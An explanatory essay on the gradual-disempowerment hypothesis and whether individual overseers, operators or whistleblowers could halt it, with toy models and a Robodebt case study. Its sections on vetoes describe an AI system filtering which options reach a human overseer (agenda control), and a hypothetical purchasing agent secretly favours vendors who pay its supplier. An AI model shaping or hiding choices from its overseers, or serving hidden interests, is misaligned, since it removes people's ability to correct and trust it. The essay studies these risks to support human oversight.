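# Whether individual overseers can prevent gradual disempowerment by AI systems

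## What gradual disempowerment is and where one person might intervene

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI systems take over the work and decisions through which people exercised it. This could happen without anyone seizing power or any machine rebelling. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. A version appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. If the hypothesis is right, it matters a good deal whether individuals inside companies and governments could halt the process by refusing, vetoing or disclosing.

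The argument has six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments give people roughly what they want at present, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way: what people do on purpose, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes can drift away from what people want.
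4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A firm can use its economic power to shape regulation, and the regulation can then add to its economic power.
6. If several systems drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

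Accounts of AI takeover usually describe something more abrupt, in which a system's abilities jump or many systems turn on people at once, and institutions cannot respond in time. In gradual disempowerment, every system may be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the problem comes from the incentives of firms, governments and individuals. A takeover might offer a moment when someone could shut a system down, whereas gradual disempowerment consists of countless purchases, appointments and software updates, most of them sensible on their own.

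Scholars use similar terms for related losses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses the hypothesis alongside a 2024 account by Bales, in which AI systems might dominate people, undermine their power to get what they want, or take the key role in deciding humanity's future. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes the structural loss from a smaller, "situational" one, in which talking to an AI assistant leaves a single user with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own.

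People can delegate decisions without being disempowered, as long as they keep the means to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. On that definition, an individual might help by preserving a means of regaining influence, which is a more modest task than stopping the use of AI.

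### Explicit and implicit control

Explicit control is influence people exert on purpose. Implicit control is influence they have, whether or not they intend it, because an institution cannot function without their work, taxes or obedience.

In the economy, workers exercise explicit control when they strike over pay. They also have implicit control through their wages and spending, because firms need workers, pay them, and make what they will buy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and that payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of that output for over a century. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink and households have less influence over what firms produce, unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale.

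Elections are the most visible form of explicit control over the state. But a government that lives on taxes also needs its citizens to be productive. It needs officials and soldiers to carry out its orders too, and any of them may stall or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues support this by pointing to rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue. These states depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Kulveit made the same comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, adding that oil states tend to be authoritarian.

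For culture, the explicit mechanisms include schooling, criticism and content moderation. Culture has also always depended on people to make it, consume it and pass it on, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. These limits weaken once AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material themselves.

The evidence that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them is limited. The rentier state is the nearest thing to a test, but an imperfect one, since oil states still employ human officials and soldiers and differ from other countries in much besides their revenue. The American figures show that people do most of the producing and buying, but not that an economy would stop serving people who did less of both. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they say that the importance of implicit control is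 hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live as well as before or better. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the ability to secure basic needs or freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
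|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions | AI-driven activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise on the law, draft it and apply it | Citizens cannot understand the rules they live under, and the state treats human input as a source of error or a security risk |
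| Culture | Human art thrives at the margins of a mostly machine-made culture | People can no longer follow the culture around them, and parts of it work to manipulate them |

The relative form is harder to notice because growth and convenience can hide it. Kulveit and colleagues compare its cultural version to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. A person inside such a process would struggle to point to an injury, which makes it hard for anyone whose job is to object to injuries.

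### The dispute, and the debate in late 2026

Critics have challenged the hypothesis on several grounds. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history gives reason to expect conflict, organised resistance and sudden reversals. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people still decide whether to walk through. This is a fair criticism of what the scenarios leave out, but it gives only limited support to the idea that one person could make a difference, because much of the resistance Jedlička has in mind is collective.

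Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the premise about the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan was still defending that view in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power*. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, instead questions whether today's societies serve people well enough for the theory's corrective feedback to work even now.

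Power could also pass to a few people instead of to machines, since owners who still collect the profits have lost little. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power might concentrate in this way, but they doubt that ownership protects anyone for long. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

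By late 2026 the argument had spread well beyond specialists. Ezra Klein used the phrase "gradual disempowerment" in his *New York Times* column of 18 October, according to Fondacaro (2026), who replied in *Would I Press the AI Button?* that the institutions and markets AI enters matter more than how clever it becomes. Some of the concern came from inside the industry. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, warned that competition could lead people to give up their primacy over commerce. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Whether the heads of such companies could coordinate to prevent one is a separate dispute. The economist Dani Rodrik, in Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*,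 put the responsibility on firms, employers, professions and governments together, and argued that restraint would take deliberate limits because the immediate benefits are so tempting.

### Three people and their levers

Three kinds of individuals recur among those who might resist. One is the operator, a person or organisation that runs or supplies a system and can refuse to do so. Refusing works only if a substitute is hard to find. Otherwise, it changes little beyond who does the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a substitute will usually be easy to find.

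An overseer is a person whose job is to review, approve, veto or halt what a system or an organisation does. A veto, seemingly the most direct way to intervene, depends on the overseer understanding the decision, having time to examine it and having the authority to enforce a refusal. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour that is far too fast, large and complex for them. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, a Polish report on work by the researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, explains how oversight deteriorates. The reviewer of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps on its own, has to reconstruct what the agent did, which can be harder than doing part of the work. Under a stream of requests, reviewers start to take fluent language or references as signs of correctness. While the agent performs well, they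 also get no practice at taking over, so their skill is weakest in the rare case that requires it. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the readiness to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Mitchell and her co-authors propose that reviewers state their reasons before they approve anything important. Speaking to CBS News, Mitchell called this kind of delay "strategic friction".

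A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowing requires a fact the insider can disclose and a recipient with power, such as a regulator, a court, a legislature or a public able to exert pressure. In gradual disempowerment, both may be missing. If each step is legal and the company announces it in a press release, the insider has nothing secret to disclose.

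### One firm, three handovers

Suppose a firm called Alder makes water pumps. It begins by giving purchasing to an AI agent, which compares vendors and places orders, while a human buyer approves anything above a set price. This works well at twenty orders a day. The buyer knows the parts and blocks an order for seals that would fail in salt water. At four hundred orders a day, she has about a minute for each and approves nearly all of them. The agent's supplier could withdraw it, but Alder would then rent a rival's. A whistleblower is in the best position to intervene. If a developer at the supplier finds that the agent favours vendors who pay the supplier a commission, he can report this to a competition authority with a document as evidence.

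Pleased with the savings, Alder lets the system screen job applicants and advise how many people each department needs. The personnel manager can strike a name from the shortlist but never sees the applicants the system left off it. An insider who finds that the system rejects applicants over fifty can take that to court. But there is nothing to report if it recommends software over a new recruit whenever software is cheaper, because the directors know and approve, even though this is the practice the hypothesis is about. The chief executive, as operator, could keep people in charge of hiring at this stage without great loss. *Who's in Charge?* expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents, so Alder's rivals would still employ plenty of staff.

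Then the board asks the system which plant to close and which products to develop. The directors still vote, but the system's forecasts rest on more data than any of them can check before the meeting. The employees who used to prepare alternative plans have left, so a director who votes no has no alternative to offer. The chief executive could refuse to use the system, but a competitor might still use one. Hyperdimensional describes the same pressure in a company whose AI systems do nearly everything, where managers and owners have a powerful reason to give up control if human involvement only slows the business down.

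Stories like this one assume that the system is better or cheaper at every step and that rivals adopt it too. In a similar CBS News story, a fictional hammer maker must automate or go out of business, and most customers care only about price. A firm with patient owners, strict regulators or customers who will pay for human judgement might hand over purchasing to the system and stop there.

### Stopping a decision, a system or the drift

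One person might stop a single decision, a single system, or the wider replacement of people by machines. When Alder's buyer blocks the faulty seals, she stops one decision. If the developer's disclosure leads the competition authority to ban the purchasing agent, he has helped to stop one system, but only until the ban ends or a product without the fault replaces it. Neither action stops the wider replacement, because Alder and its competitors still have the same reasons to use machines in place of people.

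Stopping the overall drift would require people across many institutions to keep or regain their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and international coordination. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and they write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome. Individuals still have a role in these measures, because a law that requires oversight needs competent overseers. One person could also have an indirect effect, if their refusal spreads to colleagues or their disclosure leads to a statute. Assessing any actual case therefore means asking whether the person stopped a decision, a system or the overall drift, and for how long. If they stopped only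 a decision or a system, it also means asking whether anything followed that changed the incentives behind it.

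## Why one person's refusal may change little

The case that individual resistance is futile rests on several premises. Competition rewards organisations that delegate work and decisions to AI, and those organisations displace people and firms that hold out. Each act of delegation looks reasonable to whoever approves it, so nobody has to intend the overall result. A remedy in one part of society can also leave another part more exposed. If these premises are right, one person's refusal changes who does the work but not the incentive to automate it. Some of the premises have better support than others, and each depends on conditions that do not hold everywhere.

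### Competition and the firms that hold out

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, which would put firms with strict human oversight at a disadvantage. Replacing staff with AI can also cut costs, because a human expert needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must meet minimum wage and workplace safety rules and pay social security contributions for their staff, and few comparable rules apply to AI. People who think software will soon do a job have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to train them, which makes automation more necessary.

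Governments worry about falling behind rival states, but a ruler who fears disobedience has another reason to automate the posts whose holders could disobey. Unlike human officials, AI systems that a government successfully controls do not build independent power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction. An official's refusal might therefore stop one order but also strengthen the case for replacing officials.

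Kulveit and colleagues conclude from pressures like these that people who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defends a similar view of technology in general. Critics of technological determinism often say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replied in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In his view, many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

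Dafoe calls this theory military–economic adaptationism. He thinks people can have real choices at one scale while technology constrains them at another. For example, a hospital can decide how to use a scheduling system this year, but any one hospital's decision may have much less influence on whether hospitals in general still schedule by hand in thirty years.

Competition could shrink the share of a market under strict human oversight even if nobody changes their mind about oversight. Suppose firms with strict oversight start with half of a market and firms that delegate freely have the other half. Both groups grow continuously, but the strict firms' annual growth rate is lower by a fixed gap g. After t years, the strict firms' share is 1 / (1 + e^(gt)). After ten years, their share is about 27% if the gap is 10 percentage points a year, or about 38% if it is 5 points.

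"Displaced" is a strong word for what happens to the strict firms. If they grow at 2% a year and the others at 12%, the strict firms are still 22% larger after ten years, although their share has almost halved. Their owners might see nothing wrong. This result depends entirely on the assumed gap in growth rates. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a gap will open but do not estimate its size.

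In the model, one chief executive's refusal to delegate makes a visible difference in a market with a few large firms, but not in one with a thousand small firms. Suppose ten equal firms make up the strict half of the market. If one of them had delegated from the start, the strict share after ten years would be about 23% instead of 27%.

### Replacing the person who refuses

Most people who might refuse do not run a firm. They hold a post, and their employer can give it to someone else. A second illustrative model estimates how much delay a refusal causes. Let r be the chance that the employer finds a replacement, τ the time this takes, and T the period for which the refusal holds if nobody replaces the refuser. Then:

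expected delay = (1 − r)T + rτ

Suppose an overseer who refuses has a 95% chance of being replaced, finding a replacement takes two months, and the refusal would last ten years (T = 120 months) if no one replaced them. The expected delay is 0.05 × 120 + 0.95 × 2 = 7.9 months. The table varies the other assumptions while keeping T at 120 months.

| Hypothetical post | Chance of replacement (r) | Time to replace (τ) | Expected delay |
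|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post | 95% | 2 months | 7.9 months |
| Ordinary post, slow recruitment | 95% | 12 months | 17.4 months |
| Rare skill | 50% | 12 months | 66 months |
| Post that an AI system can fill | 99% | 2 weeks | 1.7 months |

The average delay of 7.9 months for the ordinary post is a little misleading. In nineteen cases out of twenty, a refusal delays the work by two months. In the twentieth, it stops the work for ten years, and that one case accounts for six of the 7.9 months. A refusal is therefore unlikely to cause a long delay, but it may still be worth making if the work is dangerous enough.

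These delays also affect only one post. If a hundred people do equal amounts of the same work and one is missing for 7.9 months, the team loses about two and a half days of its total output. But if the person who refuses is the only one who can authorise a launch, the launch is delayed.

The formula omits factors that mostly increase the effect of a refusal. A replacement may do the job badly, and a resignation may attract publicity. Refusals can also spread. If half of the suitable candidates also turn the job down, the employer needs two searches on average to find someone willing, and if nine in ten do, it needs ten. A refusal that persuades colleagues can therefore matter far more than one made quietly. AI weakens this effect, because an employer who can automate the post no longer needs a willing candidate.

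### Sensible steps and shifted burdens

Refusing is also hard to justify when each step is sensible. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview by the American research organisation RAND, policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that every decision to delegate might make perfect sense, yet thousands or millions of them could add up to a world in which no human is really deciding anything. Someone who objected to Alder's first purchasing agent would have been objecting to a system that worked. By the time the directors could no longer check the forecasts, years of good results would have counted against anyone who complained.

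Economists have modelled a version of this problem in which, according to MIT's summary, people put less effort into learning because AI gives them accurate information. But that effort also builds the general knowledge that everyone draws on. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave society better off overall, while very accurate agentic AI makes it worse off. There can also be a tipping point, because sustaining a community's general knowledge takes continuing human effort. A student who keeps studying anyway does all the extra work but adds almost nothing to that knowledge. This theoretical result shows how individually sensible choices could do collective harm, but it doesn't show that they are doing so now.

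Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a commercial reason to oppose some regulation, that states compete over AI research, and that some people with AI partners want to reduce the stigma around such relationships. An overseer who wanted to stop this process would have no single decision to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which a healthy part of society might correct an unhealthy one carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to shape both policy and culture. They also argue that a successful correction can shift the burden elsewhere. For example, a finance minister might tax AI profits and use the money to pay every citizen an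 income. This would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens would lose the economic influence they had when the government depended on their taxes, and the government would gain influence over them because they would depend on its payments.

The same problem arises with culture. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content needs power over what they read and watch, and that power could weaken democracy. Giving voters more control over the government would help reduce that risk, but would also make the government more vulnerable to harmful changes in what voters believe.

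This part of the argument is plausible, but it shows only that a remedy can create a new dependence, not that the new dependence is as bad as the old problem. In the finance minister example, citizens would be in a stronger position if they owned shares in the AI companies, or if courts protected their payments, than if a future government could cancel the money at will. Individual ministers, officials and judges influence how the remedy is designed.

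### Counting who decides

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have tried to make the loss of control measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. It is minimal if the rest could no longer settle the outcome after any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

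A committee of five people that votes by majority makes a simple illustration. Any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten possible trios, all of them human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce the members' influence:

- **Human disenfranchisement** removes people from the decision. If software takes over the work of two members and the committee shrinks to three, any two people can decide and the two former members have no say.
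- **AI enfranchisement** gives AI systems a share in the decision. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten possible trios, but only one is entirely human. The three people can prevail over the machines only if all three agree. If AI systems take a third seat, they can decide everything by themselves.
- **AI agenda control** leaves the votes with people, while AI systems shape which options reach them.

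The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. That coalition need not contain any machines; a company whose founder makes every decision already has one, with a single member. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the number and size of the coalitions whether AI has displaced people or one person has taken charge, so they also need to record who the members are. Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are now developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models would affect human decision-making. Until someone carries out such audits, researchers can use the model to decide what to measure, but not to tell how far any real institution has moved.

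### Why a veto may not help

Agenda control is the most serious of these mechanisms for an overseer because it can happen while she keeps her full formal authority. Suppose a city's transport director must approve every new bus timetable, and an AI system drafts them. If she could see all the possible timetables, she would score the best one at 10, another at 6, a third at 1 and the current one at 0. The system shows her only the one she would score at 1. She approves it because it is better than the current timetable, and that is the right decision given what she knows. She still has her veto but no reason to use it, and the city misses the timetable she would have scored at 10.

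She can veto any proposal worse than the current timetable, but she cannot choose an option that nobody has shown her. Her veto also protects the city less as traffic worsens. If the current timetable's score falls to −5, she should approve a proposal that scores −4. Even if the system is not deceiving her, it may search only for timetables that carry more commuters, and so discard one that would mainly help people who travel at night.

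In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux calls this mechanism "practically invisible", since people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate would be hard to interpret in the transport director's case, because she would approve every proposal that beat the current timetable, whether or not it was the best one available.

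She could find out more by occasionally asking her staff to draw up their own timetable before anyone looks at the system's proposal. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas in his work before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The power to demand alternatives, or to change what the system searches for, may therefore be more useful to an overseer than a veto. But using that power takes time and staff who can still draw up a timetable.

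### Where the argument weakens

Someone who refuses has more power if their skills are scarce, as the table's third row shows. Automation could increase that power for a while. If employers stop training people to check an AI system's work, the few who still know how become harder to replace, at least until employers decide to do without checks.

A chokepoint is a step that cannot proceed without the consent of one person or a few. For example, the law might require a named engineer's signature before a dam operator changes its control software. If she refuses, the change cannot go ahead, however many other people are willing to do the work. But a chokepoint works best when the person who holds it is hard to remove. If the operator can dismiss the engineer and appoint someone more agreeable, her refusal will only delay the change.

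Rules that bind every competitor undermine the selection argument. If all firms must keep the same human oversight, the strict firms no longer grow more slowly than the others, so they keep their half of the market. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Someone who helps pass or enforce such a rule does more than someone who refuses alone, because the rule also removes the advantage of replacing anyone who refuses.

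But national rules do not bind foreign rivals. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They say the structure of the international system affects how strongly states compete, which in turn affects how willing leaders are to speed up adoption. That supports Dafoe's premise, but it also means the pressure varies, so a government that feels secure can accept restraint that a threatened one would consider reckless.

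Finally, delegation may not pay. If mistakes, lawsuits and lost customers made the delegating firms grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the strict ones, the strict firms' share would rise to about 62% after ten years. The argument that strict firms will be displaced assumes that AI systems are good enough to make oversight a net cost, and a firm that delegates before they are may itself lose customers. All this supports Dafoe's advice to people who want to shape technology, which is to work where their effort can have a lasting effect and avoid places where structural pressures would cancel it.

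### Backlash and uneven adoption

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, and describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome. One is interpretation, meaning that people act on what they believe about a technology, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. A widespread fear of AI could therefore slow its adoption even if the fear were mistaken.

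Beliefs can also bring people together. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rioters broke threshing machines. The direct impact of such protests was often short-lived, he acknowledges, but skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better placed to organise. American screenwriters have already contested the use of AI through strikes and collective bargaining. He also expects resistance from people whose jobs depend on AI companies, since they would have strong reasons to defend those companies.

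Early decisions can be hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks, and Jedlička expects early choices about AI systems and their governance to have similarly lasting effects. If so, an engineer who persuades a standards committee to require a manual override may achieve more than a hundred engineers who refuse, ten years later, to work on systems without one.

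Jedlička also disputes the assumption that AI will roll out uniformly across the world. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and in different ways. In the most dramatic version of his argument, people react so strongly to the expected arrival of advanced AI that they change how companies develop it or how governments control it. He calls this a "social singularity". Warnings about disempowerment could then help prevent it.

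Jedlička's argument is stronger against the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable than against the claim that there is pressure towards it. The Luddites and the Swing rioters did not stop mechanisation, and national differences may narrow if countries feel threatened by one another. Jedlička says that his framework is not a complete predictive model. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order. Most of his examples involve collective action, which suggests that one person's refusal matters mainly when many others are nearly ready to join in.

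### Whether handing over would be a loss

Some people would welcome the handover because well-aligned AI systems might run companies and governments more skilfully and with better judgement than people do, and share the benefits. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a highly automated state could have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, and they do not regard a mostly AI-made culture as obviously bad in itself. In the supporters' view, an overseer who blocks delegation may be depriving people of something better, and her colleagues are right to work around her.

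The OpenAI employee who lectured at Harvard on the "silent consensus" rejects this future but takes its logic seriously. The phrase is his term for a mostly unspoken belief that people will inevitably lose their primacy, or at least that nobody can describe a convincing alternative. Once owners gave up control, people would live very comfortably but no longer be in charge. Some who hold the belief like the prospect, while others are resigned to it. He argues that people do not lose their standing as citizens because a neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. But he admits that it is difficult to explain how people would stay in charge alongside far more capable machines.

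His argument is moral, and someone who cares only about results may not accept it. Boudreaux offers a more practical objection. He told RAND that agency is the capacity that lets people set and pursue everything else they value. People who hand over control and later change their minds need a way to take it back. He says they might not have one, because the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complex and expensive.

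Kulveit and colleagues warn that even if AI systems are well aligned, the economy or the state as a whole could drift away from human interests. Handing decisions to AI would be much easier to defend if people could reverse it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Even people who expect the handover to go well have reason to support this, because they could be wrong.

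If an overseer today refuses to hand a decision over to AI, colleagues who believe AI should make that decision will not see her refusal as an example to follow, and some will be willing to take her job.

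## Officials who objected to Australia's automated debt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands, many for debts that did not exist. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on how this had happened. Several officials had seen the problem early. Government lawyers advised that the method did not fit the law, frontline staff complained to their managers, and a tribunal member ruled against it, but the scheme ran for more than four years.

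Robodebt was simple automation without machine learning. The computers compared two sets of records, divided one number by another and checked the result against a limit, all of which a clerk could do by hand. The case still bears on whether overseers can restrain automated systems, because the government removed a check that staff used to make and then greatly increased the number of decisions. In one respect, Robodebt should have been easier to oversee than a modern AI system, because anyone with a calculator could see what was wrong. A person reviewing a modern AI system's decision may be unable to follow how the system reached it.

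### How averaging created debts

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals employers reported, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, compared those totals with what people had declared. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as their fortnightly income.

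Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no income for those 13 fortnights. If her employer reported the earnings against the whole year, the system spreads them evenly over 26 fortnights and records an income of A$1,000 in each, including those when she earned nothing.

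Under simplified benefit rules, the full payment is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. On an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$125, so the system calculates that the government overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,525. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to about A$6,078. She actually owes nothing, and the same arithmetic would have produced no debt if her employer had given the exact dates of the job.

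Human Services had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer would look through the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to provide more detail, according to the Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Robodebt's designers planned to act on 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, about fourteen times as many for each year. They wanted most cases to involve no staff, and they left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that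 people would have to respond online.

Recipients now had to disprove a debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond. The department could therefore have expected to decide most cases by averaging.

### The lawyers' advice and how officials got around it

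A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Its policy staff also objected. They could give Human Services an opinion but could not stop it from developing the proposal.

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a brief in which officials acknowledged that the law would have to change. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet in March, Human Services had removed every explicit reference to averaging. The new version assured Cabinet that the department would assess income the same way as before and that no legislation was necessary. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Commission found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had set out to mislead Cabinet.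 It also found that the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, knew the document was misleading and stayed silent. In its view, Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why legislation was no longer needed.

In January 2017, the press was full of complaints about the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, began to look into it. Social Services asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers who had objected in 2014, to advise again, and this time she said that averaging could justify a debt as a last resort. The Commission found that her new advice was wrong, that she most likely knew this, and that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

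Social Services at first kept the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. It then handed over both pieces of advice but falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to the original concerns. In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman placed substantial weight on an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful. He was independent but relied on the departments for information, and both went on to quote his report in the scheme's defence.

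That January, an official with more authority, named Jackson, also tried to check the law. While acting head of Human Services, he asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained. The Commission found that Campbell ordered staff to stop working on his request because she was concerned the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

### Two compliance officers

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and to an internal help desk in early 2016, and later took her concerns to more senior managers. She warned that staff were ignoring evidence that people owed nothing, and wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. On 25 January 2017 she emailed Campbell directly. The same day, Campbell emailed staff to assure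 them that the department had not changed how it assessed income, which was false. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor retired in July 2017, earlier than she had planned.

Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, says that she objected in 2016 to averaging the incomes of people with casual work. According to *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026), Blake alleges that her team leader gave her the choice of carrying on with the work, asking for a transfer, or finding a job outside the public service. The Commonwealth denies that it received concerns from her about the scheme's lawfulness. Blake told the Royal Commission in early 2023 that managers had told staff to "just get it done", without regard for accuracy.

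An officer like Taylor or Blake controlled, at most, the file in front of her. Under the old process, she could examine the evidence and decide that there was no debt, but Robodebt could raise a debt without her. The online system worked so badly that the department needed many more people to deal with enquiries, so it hired staff on short contracts and, from 2018, through labour-hire companies. One officer's refusal would have done little to delay the work.

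Staff regained a small role in early 2017, when Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, required a manual step before the system used averaging to calculate a debt. But averaging remained the policy, and officials used it for between about 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. An officer might catch a mistake in a particular file, but she could not change the averaging rule, even though the rule itself was wrong.

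Taylor told Coade (2024) that she still goes over her warnings and wonders whether she should have explained something more clearly. The Commission's findings suggest that clearer wording would have made little difference. Senior officials in both departments had already seen legal objections to averaging, and some were working to keep those objections from spreading.

### A tribunal member who kept ruling against it

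Terry Carney, a law professor, had served for almost forty years on the tribunals that review welfare decisions. On 8 March 2017, sitting on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, he set aside a Robodebt and concluded that averaged annual data could not prove an overpayment. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. This was the first of his five such decisions, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

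Unlike the compliance officers and the lawyers, Carney could overturn a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not use them, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them. The New Daily (2023) reported that Carney told the Commission the department normally appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. In his cases, it accepted the rulings and kept averaging other recipients' incomes.

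An appeal would have been risky. Social Services dropped one against a similar decision of May 2018, and a departmental lawyer had pointed out that the appeal would have made the question of legality public. By giving up individual cases, the department avoided a public ruling that might have ended the whole scheme. The minister Bill Shorten later said that tribunals had ruled against averaging in at least 424 cases. The Canberra Times reported that tribunal members accepted averaging in another 114, but that the Commission found they had not considered the relevant law.

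The official in charge of appeals told the Commission that her branch could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, according to The New Daily. That was a difficulty, but the Commission found that she should have read the decision in question because her branch had already identified it in its own summaries.

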